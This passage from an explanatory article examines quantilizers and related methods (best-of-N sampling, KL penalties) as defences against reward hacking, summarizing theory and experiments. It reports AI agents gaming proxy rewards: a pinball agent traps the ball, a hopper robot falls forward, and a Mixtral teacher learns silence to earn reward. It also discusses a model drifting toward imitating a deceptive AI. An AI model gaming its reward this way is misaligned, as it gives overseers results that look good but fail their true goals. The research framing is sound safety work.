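where η sets the weight of the hidden penalty and visits count for less the later they come. Kosoy proved that, with the usual kind of discounting for delay, the agent can choose its action from the current state alone, though it may have to randomize. An algorithm can also find the best policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so this kind of quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

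The result applies to a known environment with a finite number of states, and it still adds up penalties state by state. It could cover the trading program if the state included the contents of the file, because a human trader would almost never reach a state where the file contains a dangerous AI. But a million binary decisions have 2^1,000,000 possible records, so an efficient algorithm is little help.

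Gillen suggests choosing a plan one step at a time, with the probabilities for each step depending on the steps already chosen. If done exactly, this gives the same result as quantilizing over whole plans and doesn't require assuming that harms are independent. A commenter doubted that it could often be done exactly.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

In November 2021, the LessWrong user itaibn0 argued that quantilizing adds nothing new. On this view, a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log2(1/q) bits plus a fixed number of extra bits. For q = 0.001, log2(1/q) is about 10. Since MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI's inputs and outputs and found it unsatisfactory, itaibn0 concluded that quantilizers were a failure.

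In a long list of strategies drawn at random, about one in every 1/q is in the top q, so an optimizer can specify a good one by its position in the list, using roughly log2(1/q) bits. Conversely, if short strategies are common in the distribution, the best n-bit strategy has a probability of about 2^−n, to within a constant factor, and a quantilizer with q set to that probability does at least as well.

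The second half holds if γ is a distribution over all strategies that favours short descriptions, including strategies like "walk to a computer and type this program". If γ instead describes human stamp collectors, a program that takes over the world may have almost no probability even if it is short, so the quantilizer need not match the optimizer that finds it. The first half still holds for a human γ, but there the 10 bits only select among things people might do. Gillen similarly points out that if intelligence is measured by how few random strategies do better, −log q gives the quantilizer's score only if those strategies are drawn from γ. By that measure, a 0.001-quantilizer over human actions is very roughly as capable as a one-in-a-thousand person, though Gillen warns against taking this comparison too literally.

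## Can a quantilizer be built, and does it help in practice?

The theorems assume that designers have γ itself. In practice they have a record of some human attempts and a program that learns from it imperfectly. In a paper for the 2019 Safe Machine Learning workshop, Carey tested whether quantilizing still helps under those conditions. He used three simulated tasks in which the agent sees only a proxy, a stand-in that differs from the true reward.

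| Task | Human attempts | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Minus 1 for every step before the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

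Carey played Mountain Car himself, produced the Hopper attempts with a student volunteer in about four hours, and took the pinball games from a public dataset. For each quantilizer, he trained a neural network to copy only the top fraction q of the human attempts, ranked by proxy reward. He trained the imitator on all of them, and the maximizer learned by trial and error. Carey plots results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although his description of the method gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5.

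The maximizers did well on the proxy but badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers beat them on the true reward in all three tasks. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". This is true for the maximizer baselines in all three tasks, but for the imitators only in Hopper.

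In theory, pinball should have gone best, because it is the only one of the three tasks where the hidden part of the reward is never positive, as Taylor's guarantee requires. But lowering q there didn't reliably raise even the proxy score. A shortage of data may explain this, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four games, while the top 1% in Hopper is 38 attempts. Hopper's proxy also helped. People whose robots leaned further forward tended to earn more true reward, so the quantilizer was copying good players.

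The Hopper result doesn't test the cost bound either. Carey's network predicted whether a person would push each joint forwards, backwards or not at all, and the agent used the average of those predictions. If half the players push forwards and half push backwards, the average is no push, which perhaps nobody chose. An agent that averages isn't sampling from γ, so the 1/q limit doesn't apply to it.

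### A language model as the base distribution

Language models learn from a far larger record of human behaviour and assign a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so designers can sample from one without writing γ down. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn suggests a prompt that introduces a good person who wants to accomplish a task and is about to describe how. The model's probabilities for that description then serve as γ. However, the speaker may not be a good person, because the prompt fits a bad person who believes himself good just as well.

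The simplest way to select among the outputs is best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a program trained on human judgments to rate outputs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-N sampling as one of the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers without retraining it.

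Best-of-N has its own version of Taylor's bound. An output can win only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability in a single draw:

P(y) ≤ N × γ(y).

The rest of Taylor's proof carries over, with N in place of 1/q.

Suppose a harmful output ranks first and the model produces it with probability 0.001. Best-of-N returns it if it appears among the N samples, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N, or about 1% for N = 10 and 63% for N = 1,000. A 0.001-quantilizer would return it every time. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses the same best-of-N formula to show that a large enough N makes returning such an output nearly certain, however rare it is.

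Best-of-10 is slightly worse than a 0.1-quantilizer. Both can make an output at most ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, but best-of-10's output averages the 91st percentile and the quantilizer's averages the 95th. Designers can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing 1,000 outputs and returning one of the best 100 at random. An output y with base probability γ(y) then turns up 1,000 × γ(y) times on average, and each copy has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being returned, so the limit is still ten. This takes a hundred times as many samples as best-of-10.

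### Limiting the average instead of each output

Developers also use reinforcement learning to change the model itself, training it to produce outputs that score well. To keep it close to the original model, they usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence:

KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / γ(y)),

where π is the new model and γ the original. The logarithm measures how many times more likely an output has become, and the sum averages this over the new model's outputs. The unit is the nat. A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, because it makes no output more than ten times as likely.

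The reverse is not true, because with the same 2.3 nats a new model could raise a one-in-a-million output to a probability of 20%, a 200,000-fold increase, and otherwise behave as before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) calculate in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that raising an output from a tiny probability p to a probability α takes about α × ln(α/p) nats, so raising the same output to only 1% takes less than 0.1 nats.

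If the penalty has weight β and an output's score is r(y), the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to γ(y) × e^(r(y)/β). If one output scores 10β higher than another, its probability relative to the other is therefore multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000. A quantilizer instead multiplies the probability of every output above the cut by the same factor, however high the output scores.

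The harm this can do depends on the errors in the score. Kwa and colleagues treat the score as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true utility. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, relaxing the penalty keeps increasing true utility.

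"Catastrophic Goodhart" examined two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed. It also searched for the text with the highest score under one of them. A model that produced this text 1% of the time would diverge from the base model by 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. This particular exploit would therefore require a large divergence for a small gain, but the paper warns that future reward models may have heavier tails.

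Heavy-tailed errors can still undermine a quantilizer, because very high scores can mostly reflect large errors, as in the AI Safety Camp team's example. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, lowering q eventually brings average utility back to that of γ, but no lower.

### How selective can a system safely be?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how selective designers can be before the measure stops helping. They too assume that the measure equals the goal plus an independent error. If the errors have thick tails, they advise against keeping a share smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. They put this minimum at 49% for a correlation of 0.9. It falls to 14% for 0.99, and keeping only the top 1% requires a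 correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, a 0.1-quantilizer needs about 0.995.

Normally distributed errors are much milder. Under the rule for normal errors, designers can keep as little as about one output in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. So at the same correlation, q should stay above 14% or can take almost any value, depending on the shape of the error distribution's tail. To tell which applies, designers would have to measure the errors among the very highest scores, where they have the least data.

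Experiments with language models show both outcomes. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. They then had a small language model write 60,000 responses to one prompt, and made the proxy equal the true reward except at the top, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. Best-of-N did worse even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of responses, because at N = 50 the winner comes from that 5% about 92% of the time. From about N = 50, a weighted lottery among the N responses gave 10% more true reward than best-of-N.

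In a second experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true rewards, and small ones learned from its preferences. In some runs, a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. The test covered 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell. When the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, it was best not to select at all. Khalaf and colleagues need a sample of true rewards to set their lottery well, but designers don't have one for a harm nobody has noticed.

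Huang and colleagues tested a method that resembles quantilizing more closely. It gives no weight to outputs below a cutoff and linearly increasing weight to those above it, which caps how much more likely any single output can become. They compared it with best-of-8,192 on mathematics problems, using four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unaided language model, Phi-3-Mini.

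| Reward model (parameters) | School maths, best-of-8,192 | School maths, capped | Harder maths, best-of-8,192 | Harder maths, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The cap helped most on school maths with the weakest reward model, where best-of-8,192 was worse than not selecting. With better reward models the two methods were often about equal, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also gave the cap an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the cap's best setting but left N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

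A cap can even make harmful answers more common. Wachi and colleagues drew up to 256 answers to adversarial prompts, removed those that failed a safety filter, and returned the highest-scoring answer left. With one reward model, the share of harmful answers rose from 9.1% for a single draw to 13.4% for 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%, but a capped method similar to Huang's returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time. The second reward model ranked safe answers higher, so the capped method probably lost some of that benefit by following it less closely.

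### Rare outputs may not be human ones

Jermyn's main objection is that lowering q changes who the language model imitates. Asked for a biologist's plan, the model may at first imitate a good biologist. As q falls, it may imitate that biologist on the best day of their life, then one more capable than anyone alive, and eventually a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. The reason for trusting γ was that it described real people, which the last two are not.

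Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why even a very good predictor has this problem. In a new situation, the predictor has too little data to rule out everything the human would never do, so it gives such actions some probability, especially the simple ones. An optimizing agent can then seek them out. Their proof concerns an idealized predictor and a KL limit, but quantilizers, which they call closely related, have the same weakness. If a model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to something no human would do, a 0.001-quantilizer might do it 10% of the time. Taylor's bound still holds relative to the model, but it guarantees nothing relative to the people the model was supposed to copy.

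Cohen and colleagues illustrated this with a language model, Mixtral, playing a teacher. The teacher earned reward when a student's replies sounded positive, and its KL divergence from the original model was capped at 10 or 20 nats over the conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, the teacher was moderately successful at learning to do the same. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat version's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version's 89% of the time.

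A quantilizer that keeps one output in 22,000 diverges from its base distribution by ten nats. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so the behaviour probably came from the model's errors. The behaviour was harmless, but the reward was simple and the models were weak.

One commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers only have to be safer than agents that don't start from human behaviour. That is a fair defence of the design, but it doesn't give designers a γ they can trust. Another commenter suggested asking only for fairly good research and feeding the results back into training, so that the model's standard for "fairly good" slowly rises. Jermyn thought this was better than asking for superhuman work directly, but could imagine the gradual process still producing a dangerous model.

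Cohen and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, an imitator that considers every model of the human that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help. If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never overestimates how likely the human is to take an action. A quantilizer built on it would therefore keep its 1/q limit relative to the actual human, provided the probabilities add up to at least q. However, nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator.

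### The cost in capability

Quantilizing by sampling also takes a lot of computing power. Each halving of q doubles the number of outputs the model must produce, so at q = 0.001 it writes about 1,000 for every one it uses. Jermyn argued that developers would probably get more from the same computing power by training a bigger model for longer. A commenter suggested training a second model on the selected outputs, so that the extra sampling would be done only once. But the second model would learn them imperfectly, as Carey's networks did, and its errors could break the limit.

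A safe system that does less could also lose out to an unsafe one. Miles made this point about safety methods in general on Clearer Thinking, arguing that the safest system is no good if it performs worse, because its makers can't stop others from building the unsafe version. He preferred methods in which a more capable AI also helps make its successors safer. With a quantilizer, by contrast, lowering q increases capability but weakens the safety guarantee. Cohen and colleagues also expect a performance limit for their own proposal, which they think would allow decent superhuman performance but not the best possible.

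Miles also said that nobody gains from winning the race with an unsafe system, but that only helps if the competitors believe it. When harder selection makes answers visibly worse, as it did in the best-of-N experiments on school maths with the weakest reward model, developers have a more practical reason to hold back, because they lose nothing by doing so. They have much less reason when the harm is hidden or falls on someone else, which is the case quantilizers are meant for.
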